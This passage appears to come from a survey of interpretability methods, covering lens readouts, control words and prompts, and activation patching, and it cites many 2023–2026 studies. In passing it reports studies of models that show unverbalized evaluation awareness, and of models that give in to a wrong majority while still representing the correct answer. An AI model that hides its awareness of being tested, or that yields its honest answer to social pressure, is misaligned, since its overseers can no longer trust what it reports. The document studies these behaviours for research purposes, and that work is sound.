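B was positive with conflicting evidence and negative with agreeing evidence at all nine layers analysed. At layer 23, for example, B averaged +1.60 with conflicting evidence, meaning refutation words were about 40 times as probable as support words. With agreeing evidence it averaged −1.65, meaning support words were about 45 times as probable as refutation words. The gap between conditions ranged from 1.65 orders of magnitude at layer 30 to 3.30 at layer 25. The sign of B alone identified the condition for 18 of the 20 conflict prompts and 17 of the 20 agreement prompts.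 Each fact appeared in one prompt of each kind, and B was higher in the conflict prompt for 19 of the 20 facts.

The cancellation is exact only if the frame favours both lists equally. If it multiplies refutation words by 100 and support words by 10, for example, B rises by 1 in every prompt with that frame. This moves the point at which B changes sign but doesn't affect the gap between two conditions that share the frame, so the gap is better evidence than the sign.

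A matched frame removes the frame's average effect from F as well as from B, so this does not explain why F showed a marginal difference and B a very large one. There are probably two reasons. First, B is a ratio, so it also reflects the fall in support words. In the middle layers, refutation words rose by about one order of magnitude and B by about three, so support words must have fallen by about two. Second, the ratio removes variation between prompts, because some facts lead to more judgement words of every kind than others do.

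Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues describe B as tracking the polarity of the evidence, and the controls support that, but they don't show that the model weighs the evidence. Every disputed claim was true, and the authoritative source said so, yet B leaned towards "false". Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues conclude that the model gives too much weight to the source mentioned last. An even simpler possibility is that a word of denial near the end of the prompt raises "false" and a word of confirmation raises "true", whatever the source. One could test this by comparing "The encyclopedia confirms it and the blog denies it" with "The encyclopedia denies it and the blog confirms it", and also running each version with its two clauses reversed.

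B also differed between false and true beliefs, by 0.6 to 1.0 orders of magnitude. This comparison is weaker because, although the frame is the same, the beliefs are different statements and the false ones are well-known myths. Texts about such myths often contain "myth" and "false", which are both on the refutation list, so this association could raise B even if the model did not judge the user's belief.

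The analysis covers only one model and one position per prompt. It has not yet been repeated on new prompts with the word lists and the ratio fixed in advance. It also doesn't compare B with the simplest alternative, the difference between the scores of "true" and "false" under the logit lens.

Subtracting one word list from another also helped in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which used the Jacobian lens to predict whether a model would produce a particular marker. The difference between the lists reached a median AUROC of 0.717 across four benchmarks, compared with 0.531 for an earlier word-based readout. It also used an extended vocabulary, so subtraction may not explain all of the gain.

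Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used only one list of falsity words, such as "false" and "incorrect", but chose closely matched comparisons. They trained Qwen3-8B to treat any statement inside a "facts" tag in its prompt as true, then measured how often these words surfaced in its middle layers. In the original model, the words surfaced much more often when the tag contained a false statement than when there was no statement at all. In the trained model, they surfaced about as often for false statements as for true ones in the same tag.

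The original model is a positive control because it shows that the readout can register a falsehood. Sutradhar and Roger also ran the original model on answers the trained model had written, to keep the text the same. But the trained model also showed fewer falsity words than the original for false statements outside the tag, so part of the drop may be a general loss of such words rather than acceptance of what the tag contains.

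### With and without a retrieved page

A retrieved document is easy to remove as evidence because it forms a separate block of the prompt. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) studied why models with web search give outdated answers even when they have current information. For their lens experiment, they used athletes who had recently changed clubs. Each prompt contains a short fact sheet that names the old club, followed by a question about the current one. A second version adds the player's up-to-date Wikipedia page. Both versions end with a phrase such as "Anthony Gordon plays for", where they apply the lens.

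The two measures compare the same club's score across the two prompts:

Δnew = score(new club, with page) − score(new club, without page)

Δold = score(old club, with page) − score(old club, without page)

A positive Δnew means the page promoted the new club, and a negative Δold means it suppressed the old one. Each score is a logit, the raw number for a token before softmax. Because the player and the clubs are the same in both prompts, any fixed preference for a famous club cancels out.

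Gordon moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona. Qwen3-8B answered "Newcastle United" without the page and "Barcelona" with it. At layer 35, the page raised Barcelona's score under the logit lens by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96, so Barcelona gained 21.55 relative to Newcastle. Under the Jacobian lens, the gain was 41.87. The Jacobian lens stretches some directions far more than others, with 48 of 4,096 directions in Qwen3-8B accounting for 90% of its squared strength, so the larger gain doesn't mean the effect was twice as strong. Walters and colleagues therefore advise comparing magnitudes only within a model.

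A shift in a lens score does not necessarily predict behaviour. For example, gpt-oss-20b still answered "Newcastle" when the same prompt included the page. The table shows the average logit-lens shifts over the upper third of the layers, separately for cases where the model adopted the new club and cases where it repeated the old one.

| Model | Answer with the page | Cases | Δnew | Δold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
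| Qwen3-8B | New club | 40 | +9.46 | −7.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | Old club | 13 | +3.42 | −2.41 |
| gpt-oss-20b | New club | 23 | +2.34 | −2.39 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Old club | 34 | +0.92 | −0.81 |
| gemma-4-31b | New club | 62 | +19.03 | −21.19 |
| gemma-4-31b | Old club | 9 | +5.67 | −0.48 |

The shifts are larger where the model adopted the new club, but this partly restates the outcome because these layers are close to the output. At the penultimate layer, the readout matches the model's answer about 85% of the time. The failures are more informative, since the page raised the new club in the readout even when the model repeated the old one. In Qwen3-8B's failures, the new club typically ranked above the old one at first and fell below it only in the final layers.

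So the readout depends on the page, but the comparison can't show which part of the page matters. Removing the page also removes thousands of characters and, in Gordon's case, the word "Barcelona". A page that mentioned Barcelona only as an opponent might also raise Barcelona's score. Newcastle's score might fall just because the page puts a long text between the fact sheet and the answer. Testing a page of equal length about another player, and an edited page that names a different new club, would help separate these possibilities.

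### Scoring a wrong answer in the same prompt

Another approach keeps the prompt unchanged and scores a second word. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) tested whether a model works out its answer before it writes any reasoning. They gave Gemma-3-4B-it 400 questions with instructions to think step by step, and kept the 258 it answered correctly. They counted an answer as readable in advance if a lens ranked it first at any layer and any token before the reasoning began.

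This criterion is easy to meet because the model has 34 layers, so a 30-token question gives the word more than 1,000 chances to come first. To estimate how often a word comes first when the model hasn't worked it out as the answer, Zahedi and colleagues paired each question with a plausible wrong answer of the same kind, such as "Lisbon" where the right answer was "Madrid". When there were several candidates, they used whichever the lens ranked highest.

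| Type of question | Right answer first, logit lens | Right answer first, Jacobian lens | Wrong answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of one fact | 89% | 92% | At most 5% |
| Combining two facts | 39% | 43% | At most 5% |
| Several steps in a row | 53% | 63% | At most 5% |
| Ordering objects from clues | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

For retrieval questions, comparing the right answer with a wrong one rules out the possibility that the lens shows only the type of word the question calls for. If the lens showed only the type, "Lisbon" should come first about as often as "Madrid".

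In the ordering puzzles, a wrong answer comes first more often than the right one, so the right answer's rate of 5% or 7% is no evidence that the model solves a few puzzles in advance. Without the control, that rate could have suggested that it does. The higher rate for wrong answers isn't evidence that the model favours them either. The puzzles name all the objects, and the control takes the best-ranked wrong one, so there are more chances for a wrong answer to come first. For example, if each of four objects came first 6% of the time, the three wrong ones could together reach 18%.

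The wrong answer does not rule out that the lens would show "Madrid" for any sentence about Spain, even one that isn't about its capital. Testing this would require keeping "Spain" and changing the question.

An answer can also be readable without the model using it. Zahedi and colleagues didn't edit any activations in this experiment, but they did in another, with prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". "Texas" was readable both at "Dallas" and at the last token. When they replaced the "Texas" component at the city's token with that of another state, the model named the other state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. The same replacement at the last token had this effect in at most 8%.

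### Control words and control prompts

A control word and a control prompt rule out different explanations. The wrong answer in *MicroLens* is a control word, which the researcher scores on the unchanged prompt. The prompt without the Wikipedia page is a control prompt, on which the researcher scores the original word with that evidence removed.

| | Control word | Control prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "Lisbon" instead of "Madrid" | The question about Gordon without the page |
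| What it cancels | Effects of length, frame and topic that raise both words equally | A fixed advantage of the target word, such as being common |
| What it can miss | A preference for the target that doesn't depend on the evidence | Other changes that come with removing the evidence |

The two can be combined by subtracting twice:

[score(target, evidence) − score(control, evidence)] − [score(target, no evidence) − score(control, no evidence)]

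Barcelona's gain of 21.55 on Newcastle is this quantity, with Newcastle as the control word. The gap in B between conflicting and agreeing evidence has the same form, but it uses word lists instead of single words and opposite evidence instead of no evidence. Newcastle isn't a neutral control, however, because the page may also lower Newcastle's score. Adding a club that neither prompt mentions would show how much of the gain comes from Barcelona rising relative to clubs in general.

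*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) uses both kinds of control to study models that give in to a majority. In its example, a model correctly completes "The capital city of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". Scripted participants then all say "Rome", and the model must answer again. The paper tests whether "Spain", which nobody has mentioned, is still readable when the model gives in. The score is the rate at which the lens places the unspoken word among its top 100 tokens, minus the rate for a control word from an unrelated question. When the models gave in, the score was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B, 0.24 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

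The control word shows that the lens doesn't favour just any country. But the model's own earlier answer, "Madrid", was still in the conversation and could have brought "Spain" with it. Ni and Zou therefore ran a control prompt that hid the earlier answer. The scores were then 0.43, 0.29, 0.37 and 0.25, so the earlier answer wasn't necessary. (The two sets of scores cover partly different questions, because hiding the answer changed how often the models gave in. For Qwen3.5-4B, the rate rose from 8% to 89%.)

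Llama's change from 0.03 to 0.25 also shows that a score near zero in one prompt doesn't mean the model can't represent the word. An earlier version of the study had a more serious problem of this kind. Ni and Zou tried to read the model's preferred multiple-choice letter at the point where it stated its answer. As a positive control, they instructed the model to report a different letter, so they knew the stated and preferred answers differed. The readout ranked the preferred letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases. So when the same readout later showed few traces of the original answer in models that had given in, Ni and Zou could not conclude that those models had changed their minds.

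## Choosing the comparison prompt in activation patching

Activation patching always compares two prompts, so it can locate only information that differs between them. With a lens, a researcher can instead start with a single prompt and add a control prompt later.

### Three runs and a recovery score

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes three runs of the model. The clean run, on the donor prompt, produces the behaviour of interest and supplies the activations. The corrupted run uses a prompt with different key information, and its output is the baseline. The patched run repeats the corrupted run, except that the researcher overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run.

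The corrupted prompt is often ordinary text. In the indirect-object task, for example, the clean prompt might be "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". If Mary gives the drink in the corrupted prompt, the answer becomes "John".

The usual measure is the logit difference, LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John), and the score is the share of the gap between the two prompts that the patch closes:

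recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A recovery score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean preference. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, report an average clean logit difference of about 3.5 for GPT-2 small, which makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. Suppose the corrupted prompt gives −3.5, and patching one attention head raises this to −2.1. The patch closes 1.4 of the 7-point gap between the prompts, so it scores 0.2. If the corrupted prompt had instead contained three unrelated names, it would have given little evidence for either Mary or John, and the logit difference would have been near 0. The gap would then have been about 3.5, and the same rise of 1.4 would have scored about 0.4.

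Subtracting the wrong name's logit cancels the effect of a head that makes every name more likely, as the control word does in a lens experiment. But the logit difference can also rise because the patch damages the model. In the example, a patch that destroyed the preference for "John" without adding one for the other name would move the logit difference from −3.5 to 0 and score 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend also checking the scores of the individual answers. Copying an activation from an unrelated prompt would also help show how much damage alone contributes.

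The probability of the right answer can miss heads that work against that answer if it is already low on the corrupted prompt. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by changing who gives the drink, this probability averaged only 0.03, so such a head could lower the average by at most 0.03. The measure missed one of two known heads of this kind.

### What each comparison can locate

An activation from "The Colosseum is in" contains information about the landmark, the language, and the kind of fact being stated. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the comparison prompt determines which of these patching can detect. "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark, while an Italian translation changes the language. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" keeps the landmark but changes which attribute the model has to recall. A component that favours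 place names regardless of the landmark would show no effect when "Louvre" replaces "Colosseum", although the model may need it to answer.

The indirect-object task allows finer distinctions. The answer in the clean sentence is "Mary", the second name. The table, which mostly follows a list by Heimersheim and Nanda, shows what several comparison sentences change.

| People who went to the store | Giver | Answer | What differs from the clean sentence |
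|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | Mary | John | The answer and its place in the sentence |
| Mary and John | Mary | John | The answer, but not its place |
| Mary and John | John | Mary | The answer's place, but not the answer |
| John and Mary | Alice | None | Whether a name is repeated |
| Alice and Bob | Charlie | None | All the names, and whether one is repeated |

These differences affect which components a researcher finds, and a single comparison can miss heads that are central to the task. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of how GPT-2 small performs the task. Some heads detect the repeated name, "S-inhibition" heads steer attention away from it, and three "name mover" heads copy the other name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the giver, as in the first row, they found only one of the three name movers using the logit difference. When they instead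 changed the two names in the opening clause, they found all three with almost every variant of the method.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, accordingly uses two comparison prompts, one that changes the letter of the correct option and another that changes its content. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) gives a vision-language model the same picture of an unusually coloured object with two different prompts. One asks for an answer from the picture and the other for an answer from general knowledge, so patching locates where the model chooses between the two sources. The benchmark described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) fixes a counterfactual for every example, because scores would not be comparable if each entrant chose its own.

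Patching usually copies an activation to the same position in the other prompt, so the two prompts must also line up token by token. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) therefore limits its patching experiments to replaced and misspelled words, leaving out deletions and insertions.

### Noise or another word

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues studied factual recall with an influential early method that did not need a second sentence. They added random Gaussian noise to the embeddings (the initial vectors) of the subject's tokens, such as those of "Eiffel Tower", then restored clean activations and checked whether the answer "Paris" returned. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with symmetric token replacement, which swaps the subject for a similar one with the same number of tokens, such as "Colosseum".

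For factual recall, they used 145 pairs of prompts and GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family. At the last token of the subject, they restored the outputs of five neighbouring multilayer perceptrons at a time. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, which agreed with Meng and colleagues' claim that the model recalls facts in its early-middle layers. With token replacement, the peak was hardly noticeable. Across different numbers of restored layers, it was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. (Restoring several layers together also sharpens the picture. Under noise, the peak for five layers was 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects.)

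One experiment on the indirect-object task corrupted the second mention of the repeated name in 500 prompts, either by replacing the name or by adding noise. It then patched each head in turn and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When effects were measured by probability, replacement detected three of the four S-inhibition heads and neither of the two duplicate-detecting heads, while noise detected two S-inhibition heads and one duplicate-detecting head. Noise also made another duplicate-detecting head appear to harm performance, although earlier work had shown that it helps.

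Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing as well as removing the name. On clean prompts, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the right name. Replacing the name preserved this pattern but switched which name received the attention, while adding noise split the attention between the two names, 26% to 21%. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered the full logit difference after replacement (1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacement wherever a suitable word exists, because it produces inputs like those the model normally processes.

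This evidence supports their recommendation for the indirect-object task, but it doesn't prove that the peak in factual recall was an artefact. Noise only removes the Eiffel Tower, whereas replacing it with another landmark also adds evidence for "Rome", which the patched activation has to outweigh. The two methods could therefore give different results even if noise did no other damage. Zhang and Nanda don't call the results from noise inflated, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak. Heimersheim and Nanda mention another practical drawback of noise, which is that the model can still recover the right answer if the noise is slightly too weak.

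### Restoring an effect and destroying it

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying activations from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the two directions can lead to different conclusions. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether they are necessary to maintain it.

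In their invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and makes "Prize" more likely. The corrupted prompt consists of two random words. Restoring only the head's output in the corrupted run does not recover "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing, so a researcher who tried only restoration would miss the head. Corrupting the head's output in the clean run would reveal its role, because this stops the model from predicting "Prize".

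When two components can each supply the answer alone, restoring either one recovers the answer, but destroying either one has no effect because the other takes over. Language models contain such backups, though they are usually imperfect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which backups made up for about 70% of a lost contribution. A null result from only restoring or only destroying a component is therefore weak evidence that it plays no part.

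A positive result also needs careful interpretation. In the example, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", but only because the neuron's saved activation already includes the head's effect.

### Patching along a single direction

To isolate one piece of information within an activation, researchers patch along a single direction v, a vector of length 1:

h(patched) = h(B) + [v·h(A) − v·h(B)] v

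This patch replaces the component of prompt B's activation along the direction v with prompt A's and leaves the rest unchanged. Distributed alignment search trains v so that the patch changes the output as intended. Makelov and colleagues object that such a patch can succeed by activating a normally dormant pathway.

They illustrate this with a tiny network that turns an input x into three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The output always equals x, and h₃ alone carries it. The value h₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. Patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what patching h₃ would have produced, even though h₃ is unchanged. Because the patched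 direction combines h₁ and h₂, the difference in h₁ between the two runs makes h₂ nonzero, which never happens in an ordinary run.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, using pairs of sentences that differ only in the order of the first two names, as in the third row of the table above. The right answer is the same in both sentences, so the recovery formula would divide by roughly zero. They instead measured how much of the clean logit difference a patch removed. Copying the position signal from the other sentence should direct the model to the wrong name. If the patch removes 100% of the difference, the model has no preference between the two names on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong one.

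| What they patched | Multilayer perceptron, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that cannot affect later computation by itself. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues approximated this as the part that doesn't affect where the name movers attend. It would be a mistake to conclude from the 46.7% alone that the multilayer perceptron carries the position of the names, because patching its whole activation moved the output slightly the other way, and most of the direction's effect depended on the disconnected part. A better pair of prompts wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because these prompts already differed in only one respect.

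One way to defend a finding of this kind is to run the checks that Makelov and colleagues ran on the residual-stream direction. Its effect remained large when they removed the disconnected part, and patching the whole activation had a similar effect. They also found that the S-inhibition heads write to this direction, and that it closely matches the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive (a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions).

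Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that the test can reject a good direction. In the tiny network, removing the disconnected part of h₃ leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it gives 1.8 instead of 5. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the output to 5, but the same is true for the remainder of the misleading direction, because only one direction in this network affects the output. So neither version of the test favours the right direction here.

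Wu and colleagues also object that the direction in the multilayer perceptron changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to the answer, so one can matter without changing the answer alone. Makelov and colleagues' experiments on factual recall avoid this dispute because the trained directions did change answers, for example from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction or patched the whole activation.

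Even the successful direction had a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it, 140.7% against 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. A part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction, so the rest contributed about −17 points in the residual stream and −55 in the multilayer perceptron. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that training which always rewards a larger effect selects such directions, and that training toward the effect the network itself produces removed most of the excess. An unusually large effect along a trained direction is therefore not stronger evidence that the direction carries the information, and the whole-activation patch is a necessary comparison.

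### From symbols to written evidence

In the indirect-object task, researchers can replace one name with another without changing the rest of the sentence. Written evidence is harder to change this way because a report that supports a different conclusion usually contains different words, which may have associations of their own. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, addressed this problem by selecting heads on prompts made of symbols and then testing the same heads on written reports.

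Each symbolic prompt contains 200 symbols, some B and the rest C, followed by 50 As and a request to choose between "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. Li and colleagues raised the number of Bs from 50 to 150, keeping the wording and length fixed, and measured how the logit difference between the two words changed. They used Pythia-410M, a small model with 384 attention heads, and tested four ways of ordering the symbols.

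They selected heads by two criteria, one for destroying an effect and one for restoring it. Setting the heads' outputs to zero (ablation) should remove the effect of the count, and replacing them with their averages from the opposite count should reproduce it, in both directions. They first kept the heads that contributed most directly to the logit difference, then added heads one at a time, scoring each set as a whole.

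Ablating sets of 1 to 12 heads removed between 65.5% and 91.6% of the effect, depending on the order of the symbols. Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed 2% to 7%. A search could find heads with large effects by chance, so Li and colleagues also repeated the entire selection 99 times with the high and low counts randomly exchanged. They did this for the one ordering with enough distinct prompts, and no repetition matched the real result.

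However, changing the number of Bs also changes their positions. Rearranging a fixed number of symbols shifted the logit difference by 0.32 to 1.85, comparable in size to many of the count effects, which ranged from 0.24 to 3.18.

The written task gives the model 16 reports about an item that is, for example, either open or closed. The model must answer whether more reports indicate "open" than "closed", and then answer the reversed question. "The item is open" and "the item is not closed" both support the same state. Counting words cannot reveal the answer, because Li and colleagues mixed these forms so that every prompt has eight mentions of each state word and eight negative reports, whichever state has the majority.

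Asking both ways exposes a model that ignores the reports and always answers yes to one version and no to the other. Such a model would get both questions right whenever one state had the majority and never when the other did. Pythia-410M got both right in at least 58.3% of cases whichever state had the majority, and its overall accuracy was 77.2%. The table shows the results when Li and colleagues ablated eight heads. They had selected the symbolic set using the answers "yes" and "no", without any written reports, and they tested all the sets on new state words and new phrasing.

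| How they chose the eight heads | Effect of the evidence removed | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| On written reports | 73% | 15.2 points |
| On symbols | 43% | 8.2 points |
| At random, from the same layers | 6% | 0.8 points |

Subtracting the random control leaves a loss of 7.4 points for the heads chosen on symbols. This is substantial because the model scored only 27.2 points above the 50% expected from guessing. In an expanded version of the study, the losses were 4.9 points in GPT-2, 7.4 in Pythia-410M and 8.6 in Pythia-1B.

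The random-head control shows that removing any eight heads from these layers isn't enough to cause the loss, but not that the selected heads process evidence. Both tasks end in "yes" or "no", and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the shared heads might simply help to produce that answer. Some of their other results make this plausible. The selected heads had almost no effect when the researchers intervened at the symbols' positions instead of the end of the prompt. Heads selected for "various" and "successful" removed 77% of the count effect on "yes" versus "no", but only 38% of the effect on "cat" versus "dog", so their influence depends partly on the answer words. A stricter control would ablate eight heads selected on yes-or-no questions that don't involve weighing evidence. If accuracy on the reports again fell by about 8 points, the heads' role in producing the answer could explain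 the whole result.

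## Patching from unrelated prompts and at unrelated positions

A patch can change the output merely by disturbing the model, so researchers also patch the same position with activations from an unrelated prompt, or patch a different position.

### A rhyme for a line not yet written

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) uses patching to look for the point where a model settles on a rhyme. The prompt gives the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the model writes the second, which might end in "night". In the donor prompt, the first line ends in "fear". Ma and Rui copied the activation at "fear" over the one at "fright", one layer at a time, and let the model finish the couplet. One patched line ended in "appear". Their measure, the corrupt rhyme rate, is the share of second lines that rhyme with the donor's word.

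With 100 lines per layer, the share of lines with the donor's rhyme peaked at 0.96 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.90 in Qwen3-32B. In two controls, Ma and Rui replaced the donor's activation with a vector of zeros or with the activation at the same token position in "The weather outside is warm and sunny today, and the birds are singing." Both controls gave rates near zero at every layer, and the upper end of the 95% interval never exceeded 0.17. With about 80 lines per layer, an upper end of 0.17 corresponds to roughly 7 observed lines with the donor's rhyme at the layer with the highest rate. The comparison slightly overstates the patch's advantage, because the two peaks come from fright/fear alone and the controls pool several word pairs. Across five pairs, Qwen's peak was 0.74, still far above the controls.

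So general disturbance does not explain the effect. However, this control was fairly easy to pass, because English has many rhyme families and a damaged model that wrote an arbitrary second line would rarely rhyme with "fear". It would help to know how often the control lines still rhymed with "fright". If the weather activation removed the old rhyme without adding the new one, that would show that the control disturbed the model and that disturbance alone was not enough to produce the new rhyme.

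The controls also don't show which property of "fear" matters. A donor that shared only its topic would probably fail. The words in each pair are close in meaning (the others include doom/dread and grief/pain), so the receiving prompt already has the right topic, yet it doesn't produce the donor's rhyme on its own. In Gemma-3-12B, for example, patching the newline after the first line left "fright" in place, and none of the 100 lines across the five pairs took the donor's rhyme.

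A donor that shared only the sound might well succeed. A direct test would be to patch from a first line about something else that ends in "beer". Ma and Rui have indirect evidence from another experiment. They averaged activations over 100 lines from each of ten rhyme families and added the difference between two families' averages to the model's activation. Averaging should cancel most of what is specific to one word or topic, and adding the difference still redirected the rhyme at the same positions as patching did. But lines in one family may often end in the same few words, so some information about particular words could remain.

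### When the wrong donor also works

Patching from an unrelated prompt doesn't always give a result near zero. In Ding and Zhang's experiment on yes-or-no causal questions, patching in an activation from a matched question corrected 57.1% of the wrong answers, but patching in one from a randomly chosen question still corrected 31.0%. With only two possible answers, any patch that flips a wrong answer makes it right. The specificity of the matched patch is the difference between the two rates, 26 percentage points, which is less than half of its raw score.

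*Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) reports an even smaller gap. It compares translated maths problems with versions that use local names, places, currencies and numerals, for example replacing dollars with Egyptian pounds. When this change switched a Gemma 4 model's answer between right and wrong, the researchers copied the activations of the changed words from one version to the other.

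| Experiment | What counts as success | Matched donor | Control donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Rui, Gemma-3-27B | Second line takes the donor's rhyme | 96% | Near 0% (weather sentence) |
| Ding and Zhang | Right answer to a yes-or-no question | 57.1% | 31.0% (random question) |
| *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* | Right answer to a maths problem | 54.7% | 52.3% (changed words from another problem) |

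In the maths experiment, patching an unrelated stretch of the same length gave only 35.7%, 19 points less than patching the changed words, so the position matters. But taking the activations from the right problem rather than from another added only 2.4 points. The paper therefore leaves open whether these activations carry a particular name or currency, or some general feature of localised text.

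A vector of zeros has a problem of its own. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to a model, with no reason to expect it to be neutral. The disturbance from a zero vector may therefore differ from that of a real patch. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) instead keeps the length of the copied vector h and rotates its direction:

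h̃ = ‖h‖ (α ĥ + √(1 − α²) û)

Here ĥ is the original direction, û is a random direction perpendicular to it, and α sets the mix. At α = 1 the patch is unchanged, and at α = 0 it keeps only its original length. The researchers applied this to about 65,000 patches that had already succeeded on maths problems. The success rate declined steadily as α fell, but 20.7% of the patches still worked with a fully random direction, so those successes didn't require the content of the donor's activation.

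Even a vector of the right length may be unlike anything the model normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that several common intervention methods produce such vectors. A real activation from a closely related prompt is a more demanding control because it keeps the original prompt's format and kind of content.

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) used a mismatched donor as a control in an experiment where prompts give a familiar word a new definition. Its best patch covered three positions. When the researchers kept two of them and took the third from another item, recovery fell in all 142 cases, and average recovery became negative in all five models. Both donors suppressed the competing answer. Recovery fell because the mismatched donor also lowered the correct answer's score, by 7.6 to 16.9 logits, while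 the matched donor preserved it.

*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) proposes using related donors to test other rival explanations. One donor requires the same computation in different words, so an equally large effect would show that the patch isn't specific to the computation. Another has the same answer but reaches it by a different computation, which tests whether the answer string alone produces the effect. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) changed one input at a time in a task with inputs N, B and D. Patching the route under study transferred the donor's behaviour only when the donor differed in D. This identifies the transferred content much more precisely than an unrelated sentence could.

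### The same patch in another place

The rates at "fright" should be high whether or not the model plans ahead, because patching a word's activation in an early layer is almost the same as changing the rhyme word in the prompt. Stronger evidence of planning comes from the newline, which follows the rhyme word but precedes everything the model writes.

At that position, only Gemma-3-27B showed a substantial effect among the models Ma and Rui tested. Its corrupt rhyme rate reached 0.63 at layer 33 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.78), while the effect at the rhyme word dropped sharply around layer 30. The effect at the comma between the two positions stayed near zero throughout. The comma is a fair position control because it also comes after the rhyme word, so its activation could have carried the rhyme. The zero-vector and weather controls cover only the rhyme word.

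A position control cannot fail if the patched activations are the same in both prompts. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, patched the newline in the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, using pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word before it. The donor's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines with the patch and 4 without it, a difference that was not significant. Patching a position in the middle of the preceding line changed nothing, because the two poems are identical up to that point. This control can check the code, and it exposed a defect in an earlier version, but it can't show where the model stores the rhyme.

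Jacopin also found that the most effective position can be the same for almost any intervention. Adding a direction that promotes a particular rhyme word worked best at or next to the last token of the prompt. Of 30 directions chosen at random from the same dictionaries, 25 also had their largest effect on their own associated word at the last token, and the other five had no clear peak. Only the size of the effect distinguished the selected direction. In Gemma, it raised its word's probability to 0.48, while no random direction raised its word's probability above 0.000004.

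*Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) compares positions in a task about conflicting evidence. Xun trained small models on invented worlds in which a hidden factor makes X and Y move in opposite directions although raising X raises Y, a form of Simpson's paradox. The prompt contains observational records, which show the misleading correlation, and the results of experiments that set X directly. The model predicts Y for several values of X, and the slope of these predictions gives the direction of the effect the model predicts. With both kinds of evidence in the prompt, the slope had the wrong sign in 19 of 50 worlds.

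For the reversed worlds, Xun used a donor prompt that replaced the numbers in the observational records with zeros. The release ratio measures how far a patch moves the slope towards its value on that donor prompt:

R = (s patched − s records) / (s zeros − s records)

Suppose the slope is −0.3 with the original records and +0.5 with zeros. A patch that raises it to +0.1 scores 0.5, and one that lowers it to −0.4 scores about −0.13.

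In the second of two training runs, patching the positions that hold the records gave average ratios of +0.94 to +1.04 at every layer except the last. Patching the other positions gave −0.13 to −0.26, so the slope moved slightly in the wrong direction. The first run also showed a clear contrast, but patching the other positions gave ratios as high as +0.36.

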